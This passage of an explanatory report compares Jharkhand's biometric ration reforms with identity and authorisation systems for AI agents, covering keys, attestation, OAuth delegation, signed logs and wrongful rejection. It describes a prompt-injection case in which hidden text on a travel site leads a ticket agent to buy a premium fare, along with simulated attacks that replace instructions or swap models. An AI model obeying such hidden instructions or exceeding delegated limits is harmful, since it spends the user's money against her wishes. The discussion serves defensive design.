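But Jharkhand also counted grain left over before July, going back to the day each shop got its device. After eleven months, the dealer in this example would have 165 unclaimed sacks on record. The government would send him nothing in the first month and about 20 sacks in the second. If he had already sold the unclaimed sacks, he would have almost nothing to give his customers.

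The results differ so much because shops in the early areas had to account for up to eleven months of recorded stock, compared with about two months in the late areas. Rupee amounts are per ration card per month.

| | Early areas | Late areas |
|---|---|---|
| Average undistributed grain on record per shop, end of June | 7,715 kg | 3,346 kg |
| Fall in value sent to shops, July | 182 rupees (37%) | 92 rupees (19%) |
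| Part of that fall borne by cardholders, July | 62 rupees (34%) | 20 rupees (22%) |
| Average fall in value sent, July to October | 86 rupees (17%) | 46 rupees (9%) |
| Part of that fall borne by cardholders, July to October | 49% | 34% |
| Rise in share of beneficiaries receiving nothing, July | 13 points | 4.3 points |

Dealers passed part of the loss on to their customers, and the household survey showed that about a third of the July reduction came out of people's rations. In the government's accounts alone, the whole 37% fall in deliveries would have looked like a saving from reduced theft, and Muralidharan and colleagues say officials often interpreted such falls that way.

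Reconciliation started everywhere at once, so these estimates, unlike the earlier ones, are not experimental. The economists projected the trend from the first half of 2017 and measured how far the following months departed from it. As a check, they looked at sugar, salt and kerosene, which the government did not reconcile, and found no similar drop. The difference between early and late areas has an experimental basis, because the lottery decided how long each shop had been accumulating a record.

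The estimate of how many people lost their rations in July depends on when seven unsurveyed districts got their devices. An additional 1.7 million people received nothing that month if those districts got them as early as the early areas did, or 1.2 million if they got them late. Adding the 300,000 from the first phase gives a total of 1.5 to 2 million people who lost benefits at some point during the reforms, though not necessarily for good. The journal version, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), gives the same range. Dealers and cardholders complained, and the state suspended reconciliation after four months, then brought it back in August 2018.

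### Signing for grain that never came

Muralidharan and colleagues also compared how much grain households said they had received with the devices' records of the same transactions. The households consistently reported less than they had signed for with their fingerprints, so the devices had verified their identity but recorded the wrong quantity.

Cardholders had a reason to go along with this. Under reconciliation, a shop's next delivery depends on how much grain its customers have acknowledged receiving. A dealer could truthfully tell a customer that there would be less for everyone next month unless she signed for the full 20 kilos. She could have refused to give her fingerprint until she got the full amount, but someone with only one ration shop may not have the confidence to do that.

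The safeguards against false entries were easy to get around. The device printed a receipt and read the transaction aloud in Hindi, but customers often said they had received no receipt and heard nothing, and dealers could turn the volume down. According to Drèze and colleagues, some dealers took fingerprints on one day and gave out grain on another, and some told customers that a check had failed when it had passed. Customers' reports of failed checks are therefore unreliable, since a customer deceived this way will blame the scanner.

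Records can differ from what people receive even when no dealer is involved. Sukhtankar's team studied pilots that replaced subsidised grain with cash transfers in three union territories, including Chandigarh. ADRI reports that government records showed payments to nearly 100% of beneficiaries, but over 20% said they had received no money. Many did not know that a payment had been made or how to access it.

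An AI agent's signed record of a purchase would probably have the same weakness. A valid signature on an order does not show that the goods arrived or that the order matched what the principal wanted. This is an inference from how signatures work, and there are no measurements for agents comparable to Jharkhand's.

### The dispute over "pain without gain"

Drèze, Khera and Somanchi accept the trial's findings about fingerprint checks used without reconciliation. Their objection, published in September 2020, is to reconciliation, which they call a "fiasco". They complain that the trial's researchers gave the public the impression that there was experimental evidence that leakage had fallen. One newspaper article by the researchers reported the fall without mentioning that the state had abandoned the policy within four months.

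In their reply the following month, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar conceded that they should have made clear which results were experimental, but maintained that leakage had fallen. Deliveries and leakage dropped abruptly in the month reconciliation began. The drop occurred only for the reconciled goods and was larger in areas with larger recorded stocks. Nobody has offered another explanation for this. The researchers also noted that their critics accept the rise in exclusion, a finding based on the same method.

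Before reconciliation began, dealers in the early areas expected the bribe for a ration shop licence to fall to 22,800 rupees, while dealers in the late areas expected it to be 81,200. Dealers in the early areas apparently thought stealing from the shops would soon be less profitable. Only a minority of dealers answered this question, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The argument that leakage fell is stronger than the critics' case against it, but Drèze and colleagues have a good point that the fall was a temporary recovery of grain that dealers had diverted earlier. The trial's own figures support them. In July, measured leakage in the early areas fell by 120 rupees per card, while normal leakage across the study was only about 86 rupees a month. Leakage cannot fall by more than its full amount unless dealers hand out more than they receive, so some of the July improvement must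 have come from old stock, which a government can recover only once.

The two sides also disagree about which months to use. Cardholders in the early areas bore 49% of the reduction over four months, compared with 34% in July alone. Drèze and colleagues use the four-month figure and object that popular articles by Muralidharan and colleagues put the burden mainly on dealers, which was true only of the first month. Muralidharan and colleagues consider July the better guide to the long run because the state followed its own formula more closely then. In later months, records showed negative stocks for many dealers, which is physically impossible and suggests that the state was sending them more grain than the formula allowed.

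Reconciliation might not have hurt cardholders if the state had ignored old stock and begun with a "clean slate". No shop in the trial was treated that way, so the effect has to be estimated from the difference between early and late areas. Cardholders lost 62 rupees a month with 7,715 kg of stock on record and 20 rupees with 3,346 kg. As a rough estimate, a straight line through these points reaches zero loss at about 1,270 kg and becomes a small gain with no recorded stock. For a clean slate, the paper's own regression gives a statistically insignificant gain of 7 rupees for cardholders and a 77% reduction in leakage.

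Drèze and colleagues call this a speculative extrapolation based on noisy data and a statistical instrument "of doubtful validity". The instrument is the lottery, which the study uses to isolate the effect of recorded stock. The study's researchers reply that random assignment is the textbook case of a credible instrument.

Random assignment makes the early and late areas comparable, but the estimate also requires that the lottery affected rations during reconciliation only through the stock on record. That might not be true, because dealers in the early areas had nine more months to learn how to take a fingerprint without handing over grain. If that experience explains part of their customers' larger losses, the line is too steep, and a clean slate would have done more harm than estimated. The result is a reasonable argument for trying a clean slate, but a state that did so would still need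 to survey its cardholders. Neither side has data on what happened after reconciliation returned in August 2018.

### A gentler rollout in Andhra Pradesh

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar had already run a similar trial in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, with better results. It covered 157 sub-districts and about 19 million people. The state used biometric smartcards to pay pensions and wages from a public employment scheme. Leakage fell, more of the money reached its intended recipients, and the economists found little evidence of exclusion.

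Andhra Pradesh introduced the cards over several years and let officials pay people manually when a check failed or when someone had no card. After two years, fewer than half of all payments used biometric authentication, whereas Jharkhand had passed 90% within six months. Andhra Pradesh also put payment agents in the villages, which made collecting money easier for most people. In surveys, 93% of respondents in Andhra Pradesh approved of the new system, compared with 44% in Jharkhand.

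Drawing on Andhra Pradesh's experience, Drèze and colleagues suggest that smartcards would suit ration shops better than online checks against Aadhaar. Muralidharan and colleagues agree that reconciliation does not need a live connection to a central database, but they doubt that technology explains why results differed between Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand, since poor connectivity did not worsen the results in Jharkhand. They point instead to the political priorities of the two state governments, as Andhra Pradesh's wanted to improve the service and Jharkhand's wanted to save money.

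This is plausible, but two trials cannot settle it, because the states differed in too many ways. One difference that usually gets too little weight is that much of the leakage in Andhra Pradesh went to ghost beneficiaries and to households that had done no work, which an identity check can stop. Jharkhand had few ghost beneficiaries left, so fingerprint checks alone would probably have saved little there, even with generous overrides and a slower start.

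### Matching, missing links and management

The trial did not sort excluded people by cause, but its figures suggest that fingerprint checks alone account for roughly 15% to 20% of the 1.5 to 2 million people who lost benefits, and reconciliation for the rest. This estimate leaves out the ration cards that the state cancelled because they were not linked to Aadhaar.

Almost all of the measured harm from the checks alone fell on households that had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card at the start. Missing links are therefore the most likely cause of most of that 15% to 20%. Some of these households may also have had worn fingerprints, since they were poorer and perhaps did more manual work. The state also decided to make the checks compulsory before the linking was finished.

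Most of the rest came from the way Jharkhand introduced reconciliation. In July the share of people receiving nothing rose by 8.7 percentage points more in the early areas than in the late ones, and the main difference was that the early areas had about nine more months of recorded stock. Depending on when the unsurveyed districts got their devices, those extra months deprived between 540,000 and 1.1 million people of their rations, or between a third and just over half of the total. This range does not depend on the clean-slate estimate. If that estimate is right, old stock also caused nearly all the remaining harm from reconciliation, and management accounts for 80% to 85% of the total.

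The harm from failed fingerprint matching cannot be measured separately. Failed matching probably caused many of the wasted trips, and it may also have left some people without rations. The survey was too small to reliably detect a one-percentage-point rise in the share of households with seeded numbers that received nothing, and a rise of that size would have left roughly 95,000 more people without rations.

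The figures for reconciliation may also include some failed matches. Drèze and colleagues describe Olasi, a widow living alone whose fingerprints do not register. Before reconciliation, her dealer gave her rice anyway, because the government replaced it whatever the device recorded. Afterwards, he could only give her rice without a successful check at his own expense. A survey would show that she lost her ration in July 2017, when the accounting changed, although her fingerprints had already been failing before then.

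## How identity systems for AI agents work

In a Jharkhand ration shop, one touch of the scanner identified the customer, released her family's grain and recorded that she had received it. Identity systems for AI agents mostly use separate technology for each of these steps, so a website can accept an agent at one step and refuse it at the next.

Suppose Asha asks an AI agent to buy her a train ticket from Delhi to Jaipur on Friday for no more than 1,500 rupees. The railway may want to know which agent is contacting its website, what software the agent runs and what Asha has allowed it to do. If something goes wrong, she and the railway will also want a record of what happened. These needs correspond, in order, to four layers: an identifier with a key, attestation, delegation and a signed log.

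### What counts as one agent

It is hard to define the single agent that Asha would say bought her ticket. She may share the underlying model with millions of other people, and the configuration with all the operator's other customers. The process that handles her request might start when she presses a button, stop 90 seconds later and never run again. Only the authority she granted is specific to this purchase.

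Otsuka and colleagues pair the model, its configuration, the running process and the grant of authority with different kinds of evidence. Developers describe a model's training and test results in a model card, but nobody can use the card to verify that a deployed model is the one it describes. An operator can identify a configuration by its instructions and tools, but may change these at any time. A running process can have a certificate that expires within hours, and a grant of authority can be a token that expires with the task.

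Copying makes agents hard to count. A railway that identifies agents by their keys would count a thousand copies of a process as one agent if they all use the same key and as a thousand if each has its own, and neither count is wrong. Storing the key in a chip that never releases it prevents anyone from copying it to another machine, but the key then identifies the machine more than the agent.

Sub-agents complicate the count further. Asha's agent might start a second agent to compare timetables and a third to make the payment. If all three share an identity, nobody can later tell which one overspent. Separate identities would make that possible, but somebody then has to record that the third agent was working for the first, and the first for Asha.

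The right unit depends on what the railway or the operator wants to do with it. If a badly written instruction makes agents buy first-class tickets, the operator needs to stop every process with that configuration. If a thief has broken into one machine, only the processes on that machine are suspect. In a dispute about Asha's money, the grant matters most.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The paper compares this to aviation, where an ID picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other 747s. An instance's ID would lead to any safety certificates for the system and to someone who can shut it down. An aeroplane flies for decades, but an agent may be gone before anyone looks up its ID, so the ID is useful in an investigation only if the operator keeps the records after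 the process has ended.

Identities have to be issued automatically, whatever the unit. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. Most of these probably belong to ordinary programs, but agents will add to them. Officials could not enrol each one manually.

### The identifier and its key

A newly started process has no password or history to prove its identity. If the operator stores a secret in its files, anyone who copies those files also gets the secret. SPIFFE, a widely used standard for identifying running software, avoids the need for a stored secret by having the surrounding system observe what the process is. SPIRE, which implements SPIFFE, works roughly as follows.

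1. An administrator registers in advance which processes should get which name. For example, any process that comes from a particular software package and runs under a particular account might get the name "ticket-agent".
2. A SPIRE program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on, for instance with evidence signed by the cloud provider.
3. When the new process asks for an identity, the local program asks the operating system what the process is and compares the answer with the registrations.
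4. If they match, the process receives a certificate that links its name to a public key. The certificate typically lasts about an hour, and SPIRE renews it automatically.

A process that nobody has registered gets no name. Similarly, the ration dealer had no name to select for a household with no ID number linked to its ration records.

SPIFFE works best within one organisation or between organisations that have agreed to trust each other's certificates. The WIMSE working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is extending SPIFFE's approach across different systems. In its design, a credential links a process's name to a key, and the process uses that key to sign a separate proof for each request, so someone who steals the credential from a log file cannot use it without the key.

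The railway probably has no arrangement with the company that runs Asha's agent. Websites have usually recognised bots by their network address, a shared API key or the User-Agent string, a line of text in which a program names itself. Any program can send another program's string. The IETF's *WG Action*, the notice that formed the Web Bot Auth working group, lists problems with the security, scale and manageability of these methods.

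Web Bot Auth replaces the line of text with a signature. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 IETF standard for signing parts of a web request. In the version early adopters implemented, a signed request from Asha's agent would include the following.

| Field | Contents | In the ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | Where to find the signer's public keys | The operator's domain |
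| Covered components | The parts of the request that the signature protects | The railway's domain and the Signature-Agent field |
| created and expires | When the signature starts and stops being valid | 10:00 and 10:01 |
| keyid | A hash of the public key | Picks out one of the operator's keys |
| tag | The purpose of the signature | "web-bot-auth" |
| Signature | The signature itself | A string that only the private key can produce |

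A hash is a short code computed from a longer piece of data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code. The railway's server looks up the operator's list of public keys at a standard location on the operator's domain and selects the key whose hash matches keyid. It then reassembles the signed text from the request and checks the signature and the times. The server can keep a copy of the list instead of downloading it for every request.

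A valid signature links the request to the operator but does not identify Asha. The operator may use one key for all its customers, and the working group's stated aim is to authenticate a company, a developer or a product. The signature also does not show that the operator is honest, because anyone can register a domain and produce valid signatures the same day. The railway still has to decide which domains to trust.

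The signature may not protect the order either. If it covers only the railway's domain, someone who captured it could attach it to a different request to the same website until it expired. The encryption that websites use makes capture difficult, and the signer can further reduce the risk by adding a one-time number or signing more of the request. A railway that wants evidence of what an agent ordered should require a signature that covers the order.

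### What software is running

An agent's key still works after the operator replaces its model, rewrites its instructions or adds a tool. Attestation is signed evidence about the software behind the key. SPIRE already provides some, because it checks a process before giving it an identity. However, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIRE identifies the machine or container (the sealed package in which the software runs), not the model's weights. Many operators also use a model that another company runs. Their containers hold only the code that sends questions to that company, so checking them reveals little about the model.

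*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a way for one organisation to check what another's agent is running. The home organisation writes three things into the agent's identity token: the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions). Each request includes a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the receiving organisation compares it with the token.

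ATI runs several checks in order and can refuse the request at any of them. It first checks that the sender has a key. It then checks that the certificate is in date, that nobody has revoked it, and that it comes from an authority entitled to vouch for the sender's organisation. After that it compares the software with the approved version. All of this happens before the request reaches the receiving agent's model. Later, whenever that agent tries to read or write data, ATI checks whether it has permission and looks for repeated transactions and bulk reading. ATI records the actions it allows in a separate log.

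Nguyen and Husain tested the design in a simulation of eight organisations, with 14 kinds of attack and five AI models. AI judges decided whether each attack had succeeded. Switching on every check raised the share of attacks contained from 43% to 84%. For the 11 attacks they evaluated the same way throughout, the share rose from 40% to 80%. The checks added about 174 microseconds per request.

Results for individual attacks show why an external check helps. When an attacker replaced the agent's instructions, the unprotected system stopped the attack only when the model happened to refuse, which was 27% of the time. Comparing the hash of the instructions stopped it every time. The comparison also stopped every attempt to swap the model itself, none of which the unprotected system caught. Expired certificates got through 46% of the time until ATI began checking dates.

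These perfect scores are unsurprising, because software should always notice when two known values differ. The simulation ran as a single process and compared its own values directly, without sending signed reports over a network. In a real deployment, a dishonest operator could report the approved hash while running different software, unless tamper-resistant hardware measured the software and signed the report. The simulation also checked an agent's software only where a request first arrived, so it did not check other agents that the request reached later.

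Even perfect attestation would show only that the software matches what somebody approved. Carelessly written instructions will still have the correct hash if they were approved. Ramil and colleagues propose adding a "behavioural fingerprint", which compares an agent's performance over time with its declared model. This might catch some swaps that a hash misses, but it would need a threshold, as does Akamai's detection of agents by their mouse movements.

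### What the principal has allowed

The easiest way for Asha to let an agent buy her ticket is to give it her railway password. The agent can then do everything she can, including cancelling her other bookings. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency NIST, says that giving agents passwords has become common and warns that it removes accountability.

OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, lets Asha authorize the agent without giving it her password. The agent's operator sends her to the railway's sign-in page, where she signs in and approves the request. The railway then issues a token that the agent presents with its order. Several additions to OAuth let the token name both Asha and the agent and set detailed limits. The field names below come from existing standards, and the values are invented.

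| Field | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| sub | Asha's account | Names the person whose authority the agent is using |
| act | The ticket agent | Names the party that is acting |
| aud | The railway's booking service | Names the only service that should accept the token |
| authorization_details | One ticket, Delhi to Jaipur, Friday, up to 1,500 rupees | Sets the limits |
| exp | 18:00 today | Ends the permission |
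| cnf | A hash of the agent's public key | Ties the token to that key |

Without the "act" field, the railway's records would show that Asha had made the purchase herself. The "cnf" field matters because anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. With DPoP, the agent must also sign each request with the matching key, so a thief can't use a stolen token without that key.

The spending limit works only if the railway enforces it. If the booking service can check only for a general permission to buy tickets, the 1,500-rupee limit exists only in the agent's instructions, which the agent may misread or ignore. Purpose is harder to enforce than price. The railway can check the route and date, but if Asha's employer allows her to use the agent only for business trips, the railway cannot tell whether her trip to Jaipur is for business.

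Tobin South and colleagues proposed a fuller version of this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Their design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the sign-in standard built on OAuth. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent and describes its properties, and a delegation token links the two and limits what the agent may do. They also suggest translating a user's plain-language request into structured permissions that software can enforce and people can inspect.

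That translation is a weak point in any such system. Asha might say "around 1,500", and the software might turn this into a limit of 1,500 or 1,800. It might also leave out something she thought was obvious, such as not arriving at three in the morning. She could review the permissions before approving them, but if the system asks her often, she will probably stop reading them. NIST describes the same problem with requests for human approval in general, and compares it to people getting so worn down by repeated login prompts that they eventually approve an attacker's.

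A valid token therefore shows that Asha, or someone signed in as her, approved a set of limits, but not that she wanted this particular ticket.

### Agents that pass authority to other agents

When an agent delegates part of its task, the permissions should narrow. If P₀ is the set of actions that Asha allows, P₁ the set that her agent allows a sub-agent, and P₂ the set that the sub-agent passes on, then each set should lie within the one before:

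P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀.

The agent that compares timetables needs permission to read fares but not to spend money. The agent that pays needs permission for one payment of, say, 900 rupees to the railway within the next ten minutes. Someone who takes over the timetable agent can only look up trains.

This rule is not enough by itself for anything that can run out. Asha's agent could let three sub-agents spend up to 1,500 rupees each. None would have wider permission than she gave, but together they could spend 4,500 rupees. Either the agent must divide the budget among them, or a service must keep a running total and refuse any payment that would exceed the budget. Signing each token cannot prevent the overspending, because each token is valid separately.

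OAuth's 2020 token exchange standard can record a chain of agents by nesting one "act" field inside another. Under the standard, services should base access decisions only on the user and the current agent, and the earlier agents are listed only for information. For example, a railway receiving such a request could see that three agents had handled it, but not whether each had narrowed the permissions correctly.

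Within one company, a single server can issue every token and enforce the narrowing. This is harder when a chain crosses companies, because the railway would have to trust a server at each company along the way. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but that no deployed standard can verify a chain of several. Transaction Tokens, a draft that NIST mentions, would carry the original authorisation along a series of calls, so services could check that it narrows.

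Cancelling a grant has the same difficulty. Suppose Asha changes her mind at 10:05, while a payment agent at another company holds a token valid until 10:15. The railway will accept the payment unless it checks with whoever issued the token. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this gap but require more frequent renewals, and an agent that works overnight may need one while Asha is asleep.

South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* treats recursive delegation, agents that work while the user is away, and agents that act for several users at once as separate use cases. Acting for several users adds a risk that narrowing does not address. An agent that holds tokens for both Asha and her colleague can use the wrong one, and the railway will still receive a valid token and a valid signature.

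Asking Asha to approve every step would avoid some of these problems. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has proposed sending approval requests to the user's own device, but Otsuka and colleagues argue that this is too slow for agents working at machine speed. Approval requests may still suit a few important steps, such as the final payment.

### A signed record of what happened

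After the purchase, the agent's operator can log which agent acted, which token it used, what it ordered and what the railway replied. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, which makes tampering visible. If someone later changes the price in the fifth entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the sixth. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry.

An operator that controls both the log and the signing key could rewrite past entries unnoticed. An outsider, such as the railway or an independent auditor, could detect these changes if it regularly received copies of the latest hash. The operator could still leave something out when it first writes the log.

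ATI logs each action it allows, which helps explain a purchase that went wrong. But a log limited to allowed actions is little help to someone whose agent the system wrongly refused.

In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that existing logs often record isolated events without showing who delegated what or what the user intended. Their draft would link the user's intent, the delegation, the authorisation and the action. The aim is sensible, but a log can store only what the user typed or approved, which may differ from what they meant.

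All four layers can work correctly and the agent can still buy the wrong ticket. Suppose Asha's agent reads a travel website containing a hidden instruction for AI agents to choose a premium fare of 1,480 rupees, when an ordinary seat costs 900. Hiding instructions in material an agent reads is called prompt injection. If the agent obeys, the railway still receives a valid signature from an agent running approved software, the price is within the limit, and the log accurately records the purchase. Nguyen and Husain say ATI's attestation does not defend against instructions hidden in the data a request carries.

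The limit did reduce the damage, since Asha lost 580 rupees and could not have lost more than 1,500. The record might also help her get a refund, if the railway offers one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) argues that shared infrastructure should not only attribute actions to agents and people, but also shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm, for instance by reporting incidents and reversing an agent's actions. Even a perfect record of Asha's purchase won't return her money if the railway can't reverse the sale.

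### Standards and deployment in late 2026

Many companies have used OAuth and SPIFFE, the oldest parts of agent identity systems, with ordinary software for years. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools and data, uses OAuth as its main method of authorisation. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests with HTTP Message Signatures in 2025, and Cloudflare checks such signatures for websites it protects.

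Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The group's agenda for the July 2026 IETF meeting gave 40 minutes each to the signature protocol and a proposal for anonymous bot authentication (IETF, 2026). The two differ on what a website needs to know, and the choice between them will affect how easily websites can track an agent and its user.

WIMSE's credential format was closer to being finished. According to IETF minutes from the same meeting, it had reached the working group's last call for comments. The remaining feedback concerned details, and the draft's editors hoped to finish before the next meeting, IETF 127, in San Francisco in November. The format would then need approval from the wider IETF to become a standard.

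*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies WIMSE and OAuth to AI agents. The draft describes how to use or extend existing protocols and proposes no new ones. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, so the draft has a good chance of influencing real products. By September, the WIMSE group had adopted it and replaced it with a draft of the group's own, which is not yet a standard.

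Other groups handle other parts. IETF slides from July assign authorisation to the OAuth group and agent discovery to a proposed new group, while the Linux Foundation handles the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. The OAuth group's July session included talks on gaps in agent authorisation and on using SPIFFE credentials with OAuth, according to IETF records. Another proposed group would write protocols for agents to communicate across the internet. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* record strong support for forming this group, but not for the scope its proposers had written.

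NIST has mostly published questions and advice so far. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) described a possible project and requested comments. Its questions include how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation, and how to keep tamper-proof logs that lead back to a human's approval. NIST was still asking such basic questions, which shows how unsettled the field was. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

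In September NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In October it followed up its August post with a set of principles for agent identity, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The tenets are advice in a blog post, so they don't bind operators or websites. NIST also plans a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratory from commercial products, which would give companies something more concrete to copy.

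The first stage of that project doesn't cover Asha's purchase. Booth and colleagues limit it to agents inside an organisation that can control both the agents and the systems they use, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. An employer can give its own agent a name, a key and a set of permissions, and correct errors in its records. The railway has no such control over an agent sent by a stranger's customer. In its August post, NIST acknowledges that consumer cases are harder and says that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is at an early stage of work on credentials that would link an agent to its user.

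## Why legitimate agents are turned away

One could reasonably doubt that Aadhaar's failures are relevant to AI agents, because age and manual labour wear down fingerprints but not digital signatures. Some evidence supports this doubt. Nguyen and Husain gave agents in their simulation six ordinary tasks, such as answering a question that needs records from two university offices. The agents completed 82 of 90 trials with no identity checks and 83 of 90 with all the checks on.

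Even if the checks wrongly refused no one in the 90 trials, the true false rejection rate could still be as high as about 3%. The agents also had current certificates, their organisations had exchanged keys beforehand, and the whole simulation ran as a single process, so clocks could not be out of sync. Nguyen and Husain left key replacement out of the design and did not measure how long an organisation takes to recover from a stolen key.

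In tests of an expired certificate with a valid key, each refusal counted as a success because the scenario had an attacker presenting the certificate. A legitimate agent whose operator had forgotten to renew its certificate would get the same refusal.

### Keys, clocks and lists

Operators replace their keys from time to time in case someone has stolen one. The railway that sells Asha her ticket may use a saved copy of the operator's key list, and until it downloads the new list it will reject every request signed with the new key. Suppose the operator changes its key every 30 days and websites refresh their copies once a day. A website will then take 12 hours on average to get the new key, so it will turn the operator's agents away for 12 hours in every 720, or 1.7% of the time. The operator can easily prevent this by publishing each new key a couple of days before using it, but it may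 neglect to, just as Jharkhand made fingerprint checks compulsory without first linking ration cards.

A wrong clock can also cause a legitimate agent to be turned away. If signatures last one minute and the agent's machine runs two minutes slow, every signature has expired by the time it arrives. The railway can allow a few minutes' difference, but this also gives a thief who captures a signature a few more minutes to use it. Setting a fingerprint threshold involves the same tradeoff between rejecting legitimate users and accepting impostors. However, a second fingerprint scan may succeed, while the agent's signatures will keep failing until its clock is corrected.

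If the operator's key list is offline and the railway has no copy, the railway must either refuse the agent or treat it as an unsigned visitor. The nearest measurement comes from visitors looking up a file on a site, rather than a site looking up a visitor's key. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) sent automated visitors to product pages at 330 online merchants on two consecutive days. The visitors first fetched each site's robots.txt file and had to stay away if a server error prevented this. Access to the product page changed between the two days at 13 merchants (4%), most often because robots.txt was unreachable on one of the days. Operators have more reason to keep a key list online than merchants have to keep robots.txt online, so 4% may be too high an estimate for agents.

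A website using yesterday's revocation list will accept a credential that the operator cancelled this morning and keep refusing an agent that the operator has since cleared. In Nguyen and Husain's design, each organisation keeps its own list, so an agent cleared by one organisation can remain blocked at another.

### Valid credentials that a website won't accept

A signature can be technically valid even if the website doesn't recognise the signer. Cloudflare keeps a directory of agents that sign their requests, and operators must apply to join it and follow a policy. Lee's *The age of agents* (August 2025) reported that Cloudflare's own remote browser had been signing its requests since the company introduced Web Bot Auth, yet always received a bot score of 1, the score for traffic that is almost certainly automated. The score was accurate because the browser is automated, but a website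 that blocks low scores would block its correctly signed requests unless the owner made an exception.

Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Visa and Mastercard help merchants recognise shopping agents that register with a payment network. A website that relies on a different list could still fail to recognise a registered agent.

Attestation rejects software that differs from the approved version, even if the difference is harmless. Under Nguyen and Husain's scheme, correcting a spelling mistake in an agent's instructions changes their hash, so other organisations will refuse the agent until its home organisation issues a token with the new hash. Someone who runs her own agent can approve her own changes, but a website has little reason to trust that approval. If the website requires evidence from tamper-resistant hardware, an old laptop may not be able to provide it. Some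 Android banking apps already refuse phones with a modified operating system, even when the owner installed it to improve security.

The bluntest rule is to refuse every agent. Since 15 September 2026, websites newly joining Cloudflare have by default kept agents that act for a person off any page with advertisements, according to Cloudflare (2026). Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) presents this option as a way to protect pages that earn advertising revenue. As with Amazon's block on Muse, the website recognises the agent correctly but still refuses it.

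Websites that would prefer a more selective rule lack some of the information they need. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for websites to set terms for automated visitors, points out that Web Bot Auth has no format for delegation tokens, which could show that a customer authorised the agent's task. The Web Bot Auth working group adopted its protocol draft only in September 2026, and the group's charter doesn't cover such a format.

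### Guessing from behaviour

Only one of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests, so websites often have to judge visitors by their behaviour. Cloudflare's *Everything we launched during Agents Week* describes a move towards continuously rating each visitor's trustworthiness, on the grounds that both bots and humans can be good or bad. That seems fairer than blocking all bots, but a website that acts on a rating still needs a cut-off, which creates the same trade-off as in fingerprint matching between rejecting legitimate visitors and admitting bad ones.

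Suppose a website has one million sessions, 2% of them hostile, and its detector blocks 95% of hostile sessions and 1% of legitimate ones. It blocks 19,000 of the 20,000 hostile sessions and 9,800 of the 980,000 legitimate ones, so about a third of its blocks are mistakes. If only 0.2% of sessions were hostile, 84% of the same detector's blocks would be mistakes.

The average can also hide who is wrongly blocked. If agents make up 5% of legitimate sessions but half of the wrongly blocked ones, a detector with an overall false rejection rate of 1% blocks 10% of legitimate agent sessions and about 0.5% of the rest. The detector's owner could not see this difference in the overall rate, just as an average for all Aadhaar holders does not show the failure rate for farm labourers.

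Websites often turn away automated visitors. On 30 September 2026, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues tried to open the home pages of 555 merchant sites with a simple program and an automated browser, both of which named themselves and their operator. Both could read the page at 391 sites, and neither could at 105 (18.9%). Travel sites had the highest share unreadable to both, at 15 of 35, compared with 29% of retail sites and 8% of sports and venue sites. At 76 of the 105 sites, both visitors received a challenge or a refusal. The rest included timeouts and certificate errors that might have affected any visitor.

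Some results look accidental. Twenty-five sites admitted the simple program but blocked the browser, and 10 did the reverse. Another 12 published an llms.txt file, which is meant to guide AI systems, although neither the program nor the browser could read their home pages.

The visitors in this census carried no signature and weren't shopping for anyone, so the 18.9% is not a false rejection rate for legitimate agents. Neither the census nor Nguyen and Husain's simulation shows how often live websites refuse properly signed agents, and neither gives field rates for expired keys, wrong clocks, failed key lookups or attestation errors.

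When it is unclear whether a visitor is a person, websites often show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) reports that 30 ordinary users passed Google's reCAPTCHA in 90 of 109 attempts, or about 83%. Visually impaired participants passed in 71% of attempts with their glasses on and 48% without them.

Audio puzzles did no better in *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). Its 63 participants included 36 people with visual impairments, and three people tried each puzzle. All three passed on their first attempt for only 23% of Google's audio puzzles. If their results were independent, each person passed about 62% of the time. The AI models in the study solved 70% to 97% of the same puzzles, so at that rate the check would have turned away a larger share of people than of AI models. Both studies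 are small, and both tested a new CAPTCHA against existing ones, so the researchers had an interest in the existing ones doing badly.

### Ten checks, or one certificate

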